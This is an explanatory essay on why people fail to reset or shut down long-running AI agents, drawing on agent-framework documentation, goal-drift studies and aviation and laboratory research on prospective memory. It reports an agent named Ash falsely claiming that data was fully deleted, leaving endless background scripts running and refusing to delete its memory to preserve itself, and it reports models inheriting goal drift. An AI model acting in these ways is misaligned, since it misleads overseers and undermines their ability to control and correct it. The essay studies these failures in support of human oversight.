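# Why people forget to shut down and reset long-running AI agents

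## What a reset removes from a long-running agent

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, send messages, run commands and change records in other systems. Many agents stop after one task, but a long-running agent keeps working, or stays ready to work, for days or longer without a new instruction for each step. Some of the limits on such an agent depend on a person acting at the right time, such as by restarting it, clearing the text it has accumulated, removing access it no longer needs or switching it off. A scheduled reset is a planned, recurring action of this kind. If the action does not happen, for whatever reason, that is an omission.

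Most research on omissions concerns people who work with machines other than AI agents, and the remedies for AI agents follow older patterns. One kind of remedy is a reset routine, in which a person resets the agent on a fixed occasion and in a fixed order. The other is an interlock, a mechanism that automatically stops or limits an agent unless a stated condition holds. One common interlock is the lease, a permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. The choice between a routine and an interlock depends first on what the reset has to remove. "Reset" can mean any of several operations, which leave different things behind.

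### The parts of a long-running agent

Suppose a software company assigns an agent to its support tickets in January, and the agent is still working on them in June. It reads each ticket, looks up the customer's account, answers by email and can issue refunds below a set amount.

The agent is built around a language model. A program called a harness feeds text to the model and carries out the tool calls the model returns. A session is one continuous run of the agent, from start to restart. The context is the text the model has in front of it during a session, which includes the company's instructions, the tickets and replies so far, and the result of every account lookup. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) points out that tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning pile up in the context until the agent hits its limit or the operator is paying for text that no longer helps.

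Because a context is finite, most long-running agents also have persistent memory, which consists of files or records that they write and then read in later sessions. The support agent might keep a note that one customer prefers the telephone, or that the billing page fails in an old browser. The agent also has credentials, which are the keys, tokens and accounts that let it use the mail server, the customer database and the payment system, and revoking a credential ends the access it gave.

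In practice these parts run into one another. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe agents that ran around the clock on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, each on its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. OpenClaw keeps a long-term memory file and daily logs. It also copies a set of workspace files, the agent's operating instructions among them, into the context on every turn, and before it condenses a long context it prompts the agent to save important information to memory. So text moves in both directions, and the agent can edit all of these files, its own instructions included. The framework gives an agent two ways to act when nobody has written to it. A heartbeat is a background check that triggers a turn every 30 minutes by default; a cron job is a task that runs at a set time. (Both were buggy during the study, and scheduled tasks often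 failed to fire.)

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an always-on agent as one whose identity survives restarts and which keeps its own durable state and uses it in later actions. Running time doesn't matter, so an agent that wakes once a day qualifies if yesterday's notes shape today's refund, while one that runs continuously but wipes everything between requests doesn't. One of the survey's examples is a customer-support agent that carries a case across many sessions and operators. This retained state is why people have to think about resets, since an agent that discards everything after each task is fully reset every time automatically.

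### Four interventions and what survives them

The operator of the support agent can intervene in four ways. The mildest is to clear the context, which removes the text the model is working from and starts a new session. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes this from compaction, a weaker step in which the harness summarises the earlier conversation and the same agent continues with a shorter history. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, found that models from ten organisations drifted away from the helpful-assistant manner they were trained to have. Compaction did not reliably restore that manner, but inserting a single exchange did. The main comparison rests on one representative session and measures only manner of expression, so it is weak evidence for any claim about goals.

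A restart stops the agent's program and starts it again on the same machine. What this removes depends on where the program keeps its records. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps the record of a session outside the harness, in a log that only grows. When a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. This design is sensible for reliability, but it also means that a restart alone may not clear anything, because the new harness can read the whole history.

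Scheduled jobs survive restarts too. OpenClaw stores them on disk for this reason. In the framework that Nous Research's *Cron Internals* documents, the scheduler keeps its jobs in a file and logs a reason for every occurrence it skips. Closing the chat window probably does even less than a restart, because, according to OpenClaw's *Session management*, a background program called the gateway holds all session state and the chat window only queries it.

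Revoking a credential makes the payment system reject the agent's key but leaves the agent's context and memory unchanged, so the agent may keep attempting refunds and getting error messages. In a carefully separated design, the agent never holds the key, so the operator also has to revoke it at its source. In Anthropic's service, a vault stores the access tokens outside the environment where the agent's code runs, and a proxy fetches them for each call, so wiping the agent would leave every token valid.

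A full shutdown stops the program and the machine it runs on, ending every running process. But the memory files and job definitions are stored on disk, so they are still there when the machine restarts. The payment system also still accepts the key from anyone who has a copy.

The table gives the usual results for the support agent. Products differ, most of all in the column for restarts.

| | Clear the context | Restart the program | Revoke a credential | Shut down fully |
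|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Context** | Gone | Gone, or back again from a saved log | Stays | Gone from the model's view; a saved log may remain |
| **Memory files** | Stay, ready for the next session | Stay | Stay | Stay on disk |
| **Background processes** | Keep running | May keep running until the machine restarts | Keep running, without that access | Stop |
| **Scheduled jobs** | Stay | Stay | Keep firing; steps that need the credential fail | Pause, and return with the machine |
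| **Access to outside systems** | Stays | Stays | Ends for that credential only | Credential stays valid |

Some frameworks can clear the context automatically. OpenClaw starts a new session at 4:00 each morning by default. In LibreFang's *Session Auto-Reset*, the default is off, so sessions persist until someone closes them. Either way, only the first column of the table applies.

None of the four undoes what the agent has already done, such as paying a refund or sending an e-mail. A careless restart can add to the damage. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent restored from a saved checkpoint may word its request slightly differently than before, so that the outside system treats the repeat as a new request and, for example, pays a customer's refund twice.

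*Agents of Chaos* describes two incidents in which an agent named Ash deleted information from one store but left it in another. In the first, a researcher demanded that Ash delete the names of people it had written about in public. Ash removed them from its memory file and daily logs and said the record was gone. But the names were still in the context of the current session, and a second researcher got Ash to acknowledge one of them in a private conversation. In the second incident, Ash wiped its local e-mail setup to destroy a secret and reported success, but its owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's website. An operator who accepts an agent's word that it has deleted something may therefore have removed much less than the agent claimed.

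### Drift that passes through the context

The problems caused by a leftover process are obvious, but the effect of leftover text is harder to judge. The best evidence that it matters comes from work on goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its instructed objective over a long run. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model can pick up drift from another model's history.

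Their agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of the context) tells the agent to maximise profit, while messages and news items inside the simulation press it to care about emissions instead. No stock serves both goals. The researchers measure drift at step *t* as

GD(*t*) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total

where B_goal is the money in stocks that fit the system prompt, B_other the money in stocks that serve the opposing goal, and B_total the whole budget. For an agent that invests everything, the score is simply the share of its money in the wrong stocks, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.

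On a clean start, every newer model stayed at zero drift over 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model from OpenAI, drifted. The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, put its history into each newer model's context, and let that model continue for 10 steps under the same pressure. Each experiment used 10 random seeds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash now took on the drift and generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically named the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

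In a harder variant, the instructions called for low emissions during the first 32 steps and profit afterwards, and the newer models took control 10 steps after the switch. Only GPT-5.1 got back to zero every time. The others put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old holdings.

Another test resembles everyday operation. The researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions and left the rest of the context in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. For the support agent, this suggests that editing the refund policy in its instructions may not be enough while its context still contains a long record of decisions under the old policy.

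Inherited drift was much weaker in a second simulation, which had agents decide the order of patients in an emergency room and used 5 seeds. In its counterpart of the takeover test, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. The results also may not generalize, because agents in both simulations faced a plain choice between two goals, which real work seldom offers, and the newer models all date from 2025. Neither simulation tested a reset directly, but the central comparison comes close to one. Under the same pressure, the same models held their goal when given an empty history, and several lost it when given a drifted one. This is a decent argument for clearing the context, but it leaves open whether notes in a memory file can carry drift the same way. That matters because a freshly cleared agent may start by reading those notes.

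*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much larger numbers, but they come from a simulation. Rath simulated 847 workflows in which several agents cooperate on tasks such as report generation and financial analysis, and scored them on an index of 12 measures, including the consistency of answers and the choice of tools. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Stable systems succeeded at 87.3% of tasks and needed 0.31 human interventions per task, while drifted systems succeeded at 50.6% and needed 0.98. These figures are projections from assumptions about how models behave, not measurements of deployed agents, so they don't justify setting a reset interval of 73 interactions. One of Rath's remedies clears a drifting agent's accumulated context and restarts it from its original prompts. The projected reduction in drift is 63%, but the same remedy also steers work towards the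 more stable agents, so the reset's own share is unknown.

The need to clear an agent's context seems to vary from model to model. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it treated as its context limit. Compaction did not fix this, but clearing the context and giving a fresh agent a written summary of the state of the work did. With Claude Opus 4.5 the behaviour disappeared, and the resets, in Anthropic's words, "had become dead weight". An operator who clears the context only to maintain the quality of the work may therefore no longer need to after a model upgrade. An upgrade does not fix the problems in the other rows of the table, such as an old payment key that was never cancelled.

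### Why a larger context window does not solve the problem

Ding and colleagues reject the idea that resets of any kind are a stopgap until models have room for a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Some would argue that a model with that much room can keep its whole past in view and act on it correctly. Their first objection is that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long context. The more fundamental one is that perfect recall would give the agent only what it had recorded. It would not settle which records should be kept, which of two conflicting records has authority, how a record should change when new evidence contradicts it, or how a user can revoke it.

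Suppose that in March a manager allowed the support agent to issue refunds of up to 500 dollars, then withdrew that permission in May. A larger context window makes both messages easier to find, but it does not void the March message.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a capable model won't read the May message and draw the right conclusion, since it might. The survey includes a small pilot relevant to this objection. Researchers gave seven systems a series of events in nine patterns, such as a permission that had gone stale after a restart or a request to delete a customer's data, and checked them against 15 obligations. A rule-based reference program met all 15. A system with the complete history in its context met 7, as did each of two systems that retrieved only parts of it. All three could recall facts, such as whether a user had deleted a value, but they failed when the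 task required a maintained record, such as one of the permission currently in force after a revocation.

The models that read these histories had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the reference program applied the protocol's own rules, so the pilot gives no estimate for a leading model of late 2026. It still supports the more modest conclusion that a record outside the model should determine whether the agent may still issue refunds, and that a person or program has to update that record. According to the survey, a cached credential can grant access long after the user intended it to lapse.

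In the pilot, a system with no memory met none of the 15 obligations and passed all 41 checks for leaks. An agent is in much the same position just after a complete reset, because it has no stored information left to misuse or to work with. Designers have put far more effort into filling an agent's memory than into emptying it. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored state, 66 with forgetting it, and 27 offer any means of rolling back its effects. The survey included a deliberate search for work on forgetting and rollback, so the gap is less likely to be an artifact of the search.

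### Processes with no end condition

Shapira and colleagues provide the clearest record of agents left running. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. In one test, they checked whether an outsider could draw the agents into endless loops, and the fourth attempt succeeded.

A researcher who was not Ash's owner first asked Ash to watch its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes and correctly stopped. The researcher then asked it to write a timestamp into a file and monitor that same file for staleness, so each check changed the file. Ash started two background scripts that ran as infinite loops and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what ten such files would involve, Ash correctly listed the problems, including the difficulty of stopping the processes later. But it left the two existing scripts running and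 offered to build a version that could handle more files.

Ash next had a conversation with another agent, Flux, which ended by itself after about six minutes. Finally, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a cron job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

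The study shows that such things can happen but does not estimate how often. The long conversation followed from an instruction that was close to a request for a loop. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, which an owner could easily miss on a bill. The scripts and the cron job are arguably more worrying. The agent turned requests that sounded like a few minutes' work into permanent additions to the owner's server, and each time it reported success and moved on.

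The same thing could happen at the software company. A colleague might ask the support agent to watch a ticket until the customer replies, and the customer might never reply. Clearing the agent's context would remove the conversation that explains why the monitoring process exists, but the process would keep running. Somebody would have to list what is running on the machine to find it.

### Lapses, and other reasons why a reset goes wrong

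The looping test grew out of the opposite mistake. Some time earlier, an owner had panicked and taken Flux down because the agents seemed to be answering one another endlessly. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to write more. This was an emergency stop, an unscheduled decision to shut an agent down in response to an apparent fault, and it was unnecessary. Emergency stops go wrong because people have bad information or judge badly, and rarely because they forget, since the alarming event reminds them to act.

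Sometimes an operator knows that a reset is due but postpones it, often with good reason, because the context is worth keeping. Anthropic's engineers point out that a fresh agent can only pick up the work if the handoff document contains enough of its state, and that resets add complexity, delay and extra tokens to every run. *ContextEcho* found that long sessions improved tool calls on the same task, and attributed the gain to retained context. *Springdrift* (2026), which presents a system for persistent agents, reports on a 23-day deployment in which the agent kept its continuity across sessions and communication channels, which is hard to achieve with an agent that starts afresh each time. The paper calls its own evidence limited. An operator who decides to wait a week for such reasons has not forgotten the reset, but may still forget it once the week has passed.

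An agent might also resist a reset. Ash came close to this when a researcher offered to forgive the privacy breach only if Ash deleted its entire memory file. Ash refused, saying it would cease to exist as a coherent agent. The episode is weak evidence of resistance to human control, because the researcher was not Ash's owner and had no authority to order the deletion. When the owner stepped in to overrule a demand that Ash leave the server, Ash complied immediately. Real resistance would be a fault in the agent's behaviour, even if operators always reset their agents on time.

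The remaining kind of omission is one that nobody chose and no agent caused. It has two forms. A lapse happens when someone intends to act and forgets. A never-assigned reset is missed because the task belonged to nobody, so nobody intended to do it. Both look the same from outside, since the key still works and the scripts still run, but a reminder can help only with a lapse, because a never-assigned reset has nobody to remind. At the software company, the lapse occurs when the engineer means to revoke the agent's payment key on Friday afternoon, gets caught up in a difficult ticket and goes home. The never-assigned reset begins in April, when the engineer who set up the agent moves to another team and the handover notes do not mention the key.

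## How people remember to act at a later time

Prospective memory is what psychologists call remembering to carry out an intention at a later time. They distinguish it from retrospective memory, the memory for facts and past events. An engineer uses retrospective memory to recall how to revoke a payment key, and prospective memory to remember on Friday afternoon to revoke it. Knowing the procedure by heart helps very little with remembering to do it. The engineer who went home on Friday without revoking the key would have mentioned the plan if a colleague had asked about it at lunch, but didn't remember it when it was time to act.

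Airline pilots also forget in this way, even though they know their procedures by heart. For *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes read 1,299 reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of voluntary incident reports. These were a random fifth of the database's reports on airline operations from 2001. They found memory errors in 105 reports, 75 of them by pilots and the rest by mechanics or controllers. In 74 of the 75 pilot cases, someone had failed to carry out an intention at the right moment. In the other case, a crew recalled another crew's clearance instead of its own.

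The ratio of 74 to 1 is less informative than it looks. Dismukes, in *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings*, points out that a report protects its author from prosecution for the error, so pilots tend to report whatever might get them into trouble. Pilots can also look up in the cockpit many of the facts they might forget, such as radio frequencies on the approach charts. The reports can't show how often pilots forget, but they give useful detail about how they come to forget what they intended to do.

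### From the intention to the action

Suppose the software company wants its support agent to start afresh on the first Monday of each month, and an engineer agrees to restart it by hand. *Intraindividual Variability in Inhibition and Prospective Memory in Healthy Older Adults* lists the four stages into which researchers usually divide such a task: forming the intention, retaining it, initiating it and executing it. The paper explains that this differs from doing two things at once because the intention leaves the person's attention during the delay, nothing explicitly prompts the switch to the delayed action, and that action comes up less often than the work around it. All three are true of a monthly restart. Initiation covers both noticing that the moment has come and recalling what to do, and these can fail separately, so the restart can fail at five points.

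The engineer may form the intention badly in the first place. According to Nowinski and colleagues, a new intention is easier to retrieve if the person links it at the outset to something they will come across when it is due. They attributed 14 of the 74 lapses mainly to poorly formed intentions. One crew was taxiing to runway 28 when the controller told them it had closed and sent them to runway 24R. They took off with the heading selector still set for runway 28. If anyone had asked, they would probably have said that they intended to change it, but they may never have formed that intention explicitly. An engineer who agrees in a planning meeting to restart the agent every month is in a similar position. The promise is sincere, but nothing about Monday morning is connected to it yet. (Psychologists call a plan that names the time and place an implementation intention.)

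For the next four weeks the engineer works on other things. People can forget an intention after much shorter delays. Thirteen of the reports describe crews who landed without clearance, nearly always because they forgot to switch their radio from the approach controller to the tower. Approach controllers normally tell a crew to switch immediately. In the cases Nowinski and colleagues quote, the controller told the crew to switch at a point further along the approach, and the crew had stopped thinking about it by the time they got there. The engineer runs the same risk on the Monday itself by letting the agent finish one more refund first.

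Something has to draw attention to the restart when it is due. A good cue is strongly linked to the intention and hard to miss at the moment of action. Nowinski and colleagues attributed 27 of the 74 lapses to a lack of adequate cues, more than to any other cause. Six reports concern pilots who failed to set or reset their altimeters. Pilots normally change the setting as they pass 18,000 feet, but only the altimeter directly shows when they reach that height, so a pilot who is looking elsewhere gets no prompt. A restart due on the first Monday of the month is just as easy to miss.

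Noticing the date is also different from recalling what to do. The engineer may feel that something is due today without remembering what, or may restart the agent but forget that the plan included revoking an old key. Recalling the task seems to be one of the more reliable stages over a few minutes, since people in experiments can usually still recognize their instructions afterwards, but this may not hold over a month.

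Finally, the engineer has to break off other work, which *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* lists among the demands of prospective memory. An interruption can get in the way, or a habit can take over, as in 14 of the pilot reports. The engineer may also believe the job is already done. McDaniel (2009) notes that people who repeatedly perform a task and think about it in between may confuse the source of a particular memory. In December, for example, the engineer may mistake a clear memory of November's restart for a memory of December's.

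### Event-based, time-based and habitual intentions

An intention is event-based if the person should act when something happens, such as stopping the agent when the ticket queue is empty. It is time-based if the person should act at a set time or after a set period, as with the monthly restart. *The effect of time delay on young adults' prospective memory* (Leung, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists a third type, activity-based, in which the end of an activity is the signal to act.

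Habitual intentions are different because people don't form them anew each time. Dismukes gives the example of a pilot, who shouldn't have to arrive at work thinking about lowering the landing gear that day. The intention is implicit in a sequence the pilot has performed thousands of times, in which each step prompts the next. Researchers disagree about whether this is prospective memory. Dismukes includes it largely for practical reasons, since people who omit a habitual step generally report that they meant to do it and forgot.

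Habits are very reliable as long as the usual cue appears. Dismukes describes an experienced airline captain who landed a private aircraft with the wheels up. The captain usually lowered the gear when the runway passed under the wing, early in the landing circuit, but this time made a rare straight-in approach, so that cue never came. Postponing a habitual step also removes its usual cues. Crews normally set the wing flaps before they taxi, but slush on the taxiway may force them to wait until just before take-off. By then they have finished the preceding checklist and can no longer see the gate. Setting the flaps is now a one-off intention rather than a habit, and they may not realise that they are more likely to forget it.

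A restart that happens twelve times a year probably never becomes habitual in this sense. The engineer might use another event as a cue, for instance by always doing the restart straight after the monthly sales meeting. But then a cancelled meeting would have the same effect as the captain's straight-in approach.

### Automatic return or active monitoring

Most of what psychologists know about the noticing stage comes from a laboratory task that Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel introduced in 1990. A participant works on something absorbing, such as deciding whether strings of letters are real words. The experimenter has also asked the participant to respond to a certain cue, for example by pressing a different key whenever the name of an animal appears, and gives no further reminder. In a time-based version, the participant must press the key at a set time.

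The experimenter records the share of cues that people respond to correctly. Many studies also measure how fast people do the main task with and without the additional intention. If they are slower with it, the intention seems to be taking up some of their attention even when no cue is on the screen.

Researchers have long disagreed about the slowing. According to the preparatory attentional and memory theory, people can retrieve an intention only if they devote some attention to monitoring for its cue, and this monitoring causes the slowing. *Prospective Memory*, a review article, argues instead for the multiprocess view, which holds that seeing the cue can also bring the intention back by reflex, with no monitoring beforehand.

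Much of the evidence compares two kinds of cue. A cue is focal if the main task already makes people process the feature that identifies it, as when they are reading words and have to respond to a particular one. It is nonfocal if they have to look for something the main task doesn't require. In the version by Leung and colleagues, participants judged whether each letter matched the one two places earlier, and had to press a third key if the border around the letter was green. Judging the letters didn't require noticing the border's colour, so the cue was nonfocal. People respond more accurately to focal cues, often without slowing down on the main task, as the multiprocess view predicts.

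*Retrieval in prospective memory*, by Anderson and McDaniel, describes a rival explanation for the slowing, in which people may delay their ordinary responses to give the intention time to come to mind. If so, the slowing is a deliberate adjustment of pace and isn't evidence of monitoring.

More recent work combines the two routes. *The Dynamic Interplay Between Bottom-Up and Top-Down Processes Supporting Prospective Remembering* argues that monitoring and spontaneous retrieval interact, and that context affects both. Baylor University's *Prospective Memory* illustrates this with a driver who means to get petrol and may start looking for signs of a petrol station. A driver who has just passed one sign might well watch more carefully for the next.

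The dispute makes only a limited difference for a monthly restart, because nobody can keep watch for one through four weeks of other work. If retrieval always needs monitoring, something has to prompt the engineer to start monitoring on the right day. If retrieval can happen by reflex, the engineer still has to come across a strong cue that day. Monitoring fails easily even over a few minutes. Nowinski and colleagues attributed 19 of the 74 lapses to pilots who forgot to monitor, including a first officer who was looking for a switch when the aircraft passed its cleared altitude. They observe that remembering to monitor is itself a prospective memory task.

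### A cue in another room

Loft, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory*, found that whether time-based intentions are harder to remember than event-based ones depends on where the event takes place. Time-based intentions are generally thought to be harder because no outside event prompts the person to act. The researchers gave the same people two tests. One was the Memory for Intentions Screening Test, a clinical test in which participants do word-search puzzles while remembering to do eight things, such as signing their name when the examiner shows them a red pen, or asking a question in two minutes' time.

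The other test used a computerised house. Participants added up household bills in the office and had to remember chores in other rooms, which they could see only by clicking on an icon. Some chores were time-based, such as stirring the soup in the kitchen at a set minute, and others were event-based, such as emptying the washing machine once its light had turned purple. The first experiment had 79 participants aged 18 to 49, and the second had 20 younger and 25 older adults.

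| Share of intentions carried out correctly | Event-based | Time-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Screening test, first experiment** | 95% | 78% |
| **Screening test, second experiment** | 90% | 74% |
| **House task, first experiment** | 65% | 77% |
| **House task, second experiment** | 39% | 52% |

The examiner holds the red pen in front of the participant, but participants in the house could see the purple light only by looking into the bathroom. They had to remember to go and look, and the clock was of little use in deciding when, since the light could change at any moment. They hadn't forgotten the chores themselves, because in the first experiment they could pick out about 89% of their instructions afterwards, with no difference between the two kinds.

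In the house task, participants had only 20 seconds to respond to an event and had to do timed chores within 10 seconds of the right moment. Loft and colleagues have not yet shown that scores on the task predict how people perform in daily life. In the second experiment, the difference between the two kinds of chore was clear among the younger adults but not statistically significant among the older ones.

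The explanation is still plausible, and it is relevant to AI agents. If the company's dashboard shows a red mark beside any agent that has run for more than 30 days, restarting the agent becomes an event-based task. But an engineer who has no reason to open the dashboard is unlikely to see the mark, just as someone doing sums in the office is unlikely to see the light change in the bathroom.

### Checking the clock

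People who have to act at a set time usually divide the wait into stretches. *Temporal dynamics* (Fakour Manavi, Loprinzi and Smith, 2026) describes an early experiment in which Harris and Wilkins had people watch a film and hold up cards at particular times. Participants looked at the clock more often as the target time approached. Harris and Wilkins described this as a loop in which people test whether it is time, wait if it isn't, test again, and exit by acting. Later studies found the same J-shaped pattern, with few checks at first and many near the end. Checks close to the target time predict success, but the total number of checks does not.

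It is less clear how people decide when to check the clock again. In *Keeping the Time*, Laera, Mioni and colleagues (2024) asked participants to press a key every four minutes by an on-screen clock, then secretly changed its speed so that a displayed minute lasted either 48 or 72 real seconds. Performance on the timed task did not change. Laera and colleagues conclude that people mostly compare the digits on the clock with the target and do not rely on a sense of time passing. That conclusion rests mainly on the unchanged performance, because participants with the slow clock checked it more often, one of the results the team had expected if people do use such a sense.

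The loop suits a wait of minutes, during which the person never entirely loses sight of the task. In a monthly task, the wait lasts for weeks, and the engineer leaves the loop. Looking at a calendar for other reasons won't bring them back unless they connect the date with the task. Fakour Manavi and colleagues reviewed only three studies that compared clock checking across shorter and longer intervals, and none of those intervals exceeded 15 minutes. In one study, children checked less often during a 10-minute wait than during a 5-minute one. Eleven of the 20 children with the shorter wait acted on time, compared with one child with the longer wait.

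### Delays of days and weeks

Fakour Manavi and colleagues also did a meta-analysis, pooling 93 comparisons from 22 studies to test whether longer intervals make time-based intentions harder to carry out. People did better with shorter intervals, by an average of 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.09). One test suggested that studies with weak or contrary results were missing from the literature, but correcting for this didn't change the estimate.

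The results behind this average vary widely. About 80% of the variation between them was beyond what chance would produce, and some studies found the reverse. In one, both healthy people and patients with head injuries remembered better after 45 minutes than after 10. Studies also define "short" and "long" differently, so five minutes is the long interval in one experiment and the short interval in another. The average supports the general claim that longer waits are worse, but nobody could use it to estimate how many monthly restarts an engineer will miss.

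The main difficulty in applying the research to AI agents is that most laboratory delays last minutes, whereas resets fall due after days or weeks. A few studies cover longer periods. In one that Fakour Manavi and colleagues review, participants had to mail a postcard after 1, 2, 5, 14 or 28 days. Younger adults did worse as the delay grew, while older adults did worse only at 28 days.

Black and McBride (2024), in *Effects of delay and reminders on time-based prospective memory*, asked people to send a text message at an agreed time one to six days later. People did significantly worse after several days than after one. Black and Kelleher's student poster on the same project, *Effects of Delays and Reminders on Time-based Prospective Memory*, reports that about 65% of its 188 participants sent the message after a delay of one day, 56% after three and 48% after six. The share who sent it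 within 10 minutes of the agreed time fell from about 40% after one day to 22% after three. Half of the participants then repeated the task after the same delay and did no better. One repetition is little practice, but this result doesn't support the idea that a monthly restart will get easier to remember by itself.

Leung and colleagues added long delays to the laboratory task. They taught young adults the rule about the green border and tested them immediately, a day later or a week later. The final analysis had 23 people in each group. Average accuracy was 72% for those tested immediately, 48% after a day and 21% after a week. Only 10 of the 23 people in the one-week group pressed the right key even once. All of them had turned up for the session, after a message reminding them to attend, and had started the letter task as instructed, but they forgot the additional rule. An engineer could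 similarly start the monthly maintenance, work through most of it and forget the restart.

Engineers may be more or less likely to remember a reset than the participants in these experiments were to remember their tasks. Participants in the field studies could use calendars and phones, as an engineer could, but they had little to lose by forgetting. An engineer is responsible for the agent and might take more care. The engineer also has much more time to act, because a restart on Tuesday is nearly as good as one on Monday, while a late key press in the laboratory counts as a failure. However, the laboratory participants had one or two things to remember, and the engineer may have dozens.

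### Weak cues and busy operators

The quality of the cue matters even when the delay is short and the person is an expert. *Prospective Memory Failures in Aviation* (Van Benthem, 2015) tested 101 pilots, from students to airline and military pilots, in a Cessna 172 simulator. They flew circuits around an airfield with no control tower, where pilots announce their position by radio so that others can avoid them. Each circuit required six announcements. Every pilot flew three circuits over flat land with little traffic and three in mountains with more traffic.

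Two of the announcements coincide with a turn, when the horizon swings and the pilot is moving the controls, so the cue is strong. Two others, just after take-off and halfway along a straight leg, have weak cues because little is changing in the view. Pilots made 95.3% of the announcements with strong cues and 75.6% of those with weak ones. They made 88.7% of announcements when the workload was low and 82.2% when it was high, and the drop was largest where the cues were weak. More qualified pilots made 87.8% of announcements and less qualified pilots made 83.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

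The simulator study has the advantage of measuring a familiar professional task, but the weak cues always came at the same points in the circuit, so something else about those points, such as the demands of climbing away from the runway, may explain part of the difference. Pilots still missed about a quarter of the calls with weak cues, even though they had recently flown four practice circuits in which the experimenter prompted them whenever they forgot a call. The engineer gets no such practice before the first Monday of the month, which may also be the busiest day for support tickets.

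### What an overdue agent looks like

An agent that is overdue for a reset usually looks like one that isn't. On day 29 the support agent answers tickets and looks up accounts, and on day 31 it does the same. The restart date exists only in the plan, so nothing about the agent changes on that day. In Nowinski and colleagues' terms, the agent's behaviour has no strong link to the intention to restart it and doesn't attract attention at the right time.

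An operator who sees an agent become slow, repeat itself or run out of room in its context will probably think of restarting it. Operators are therefore less likely to forget resets that fix a visible problem than resets that remove something nobody can see, such as access the agent no longer needs. Drift can also be hard to see, because a drifting agent may still name the correct goal, as some models did in the investment simulation, and so reassure an operator who asks about its instructions.

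Most of the pilots who landed without clearance discovered the mistake within minutes, when they went to switch the radio to ground control and found it still tuned to the approach controller. The engineer who misses a restart has no similar next step to reveal the mistake. The agent takes the next ticket, and the engineer may not notice the omission until the following restart is due, and then only if they remember that one.

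People may still forget to shut down an agent when a display shows how long it has been running. In one of the incident reports, a pilot switched on two fuel pumps to use about 800 pounds of fuel from the centre tank, and started a clock to know when to turn them off. The crew then discussed how high they could fly in moderate turbulence, and when the pilot looked up, the tank had just reached zero. The clock had no alarm and sat in its usual place, so it did not draw the pilot's attention.

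## Why final steps and interrupted steps are left out

Some resets are due when a job ends, not on a set date. Suppose the software company wants a report on last quarter's refunds. An engineer gives the support agent a temporary key to the accounting system and should revoke it once the agent has written the report. Revoking the key is a post-completion step, meaning one that remains after the person has reached the main goal of the task. People are unusually prone to leave such steps out, even though this one looks easier to remember than a monthly restart because the engineer is already dealing with the agent when it is due.

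*A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error* (Byrne and Bovair, 1997) gives the typical example of someone who withdraws cash from a machine and leaves the bank card in it. People also leave originals in photocopiers, though they know they should take them and usually do. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) describes these errors as infrequent but persistent, and attributes them to lapses of memory rather than gaps in knowledge.

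### Memory load and the last step

Byrne and Bovair studied the error with a computer game in which players had to switch on a tracker before firing at an enemy ship and switch it off after destroying the ship. Leaving the tracker on was the post-completion error. Some players also had to recall letters during the game, which loaded their working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once.

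Players with a high working-memory capacity and no letters to recall left the tracker on about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for players with a low capacity who had to recall letters. Byrne and Bovair concluded that people hold the last step in working memory as a subgoal and, under a heavy load, tend to forget it when they achieve the main goal.

The two groups differ in both capacity and load, so load alone doesn't explain the gap between them. The game also makes the error more likely, because players repeat every step except the last until they hit the ship, and so get less practice at switching the tracker off. In another of Byrne and Bovair's experiments, which didn't vary the load, players made the error on 13 of 140 occasions, or about 9%.

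### How one step prompts the next

Li and colleagues explain the error with a model of memory for goals that Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton published in 2002. In this model, every goal has a level of activation, which is roughly how readily it comes to mind, and the most active goal determines what a person does next. Activation fades gradually. To return to a faded goal, the person needs a cue linked to it in memory. The cue can come from outside, like the beep of a ticket machine returning change, provided the person has learned what the beep means. In a practised procedure, the cue is usually the previous step.

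Someone copying a document lifts the lid, places the original, presses the button and collects the copies, and each action brings the next to mind. Collecting the copies should prompt the person to take the original, but it also feels like the end of the job, which Li and colleagues describe as a false completion signal. The person often has another task to do next, such as handing the copies out to students, and that goal competes with the goal of taking the original. If taking the original is the less active goal, the person leaves it under the lid.

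According to the model, an interruption just before the last step should be especially harmful, because it separates that step from the action that would have prompted it. An earlier interruption should do less harm, because once the person has found their place again, they still carry out the second-to-last step, which prompts the last one as usual.

### The doughnut machine

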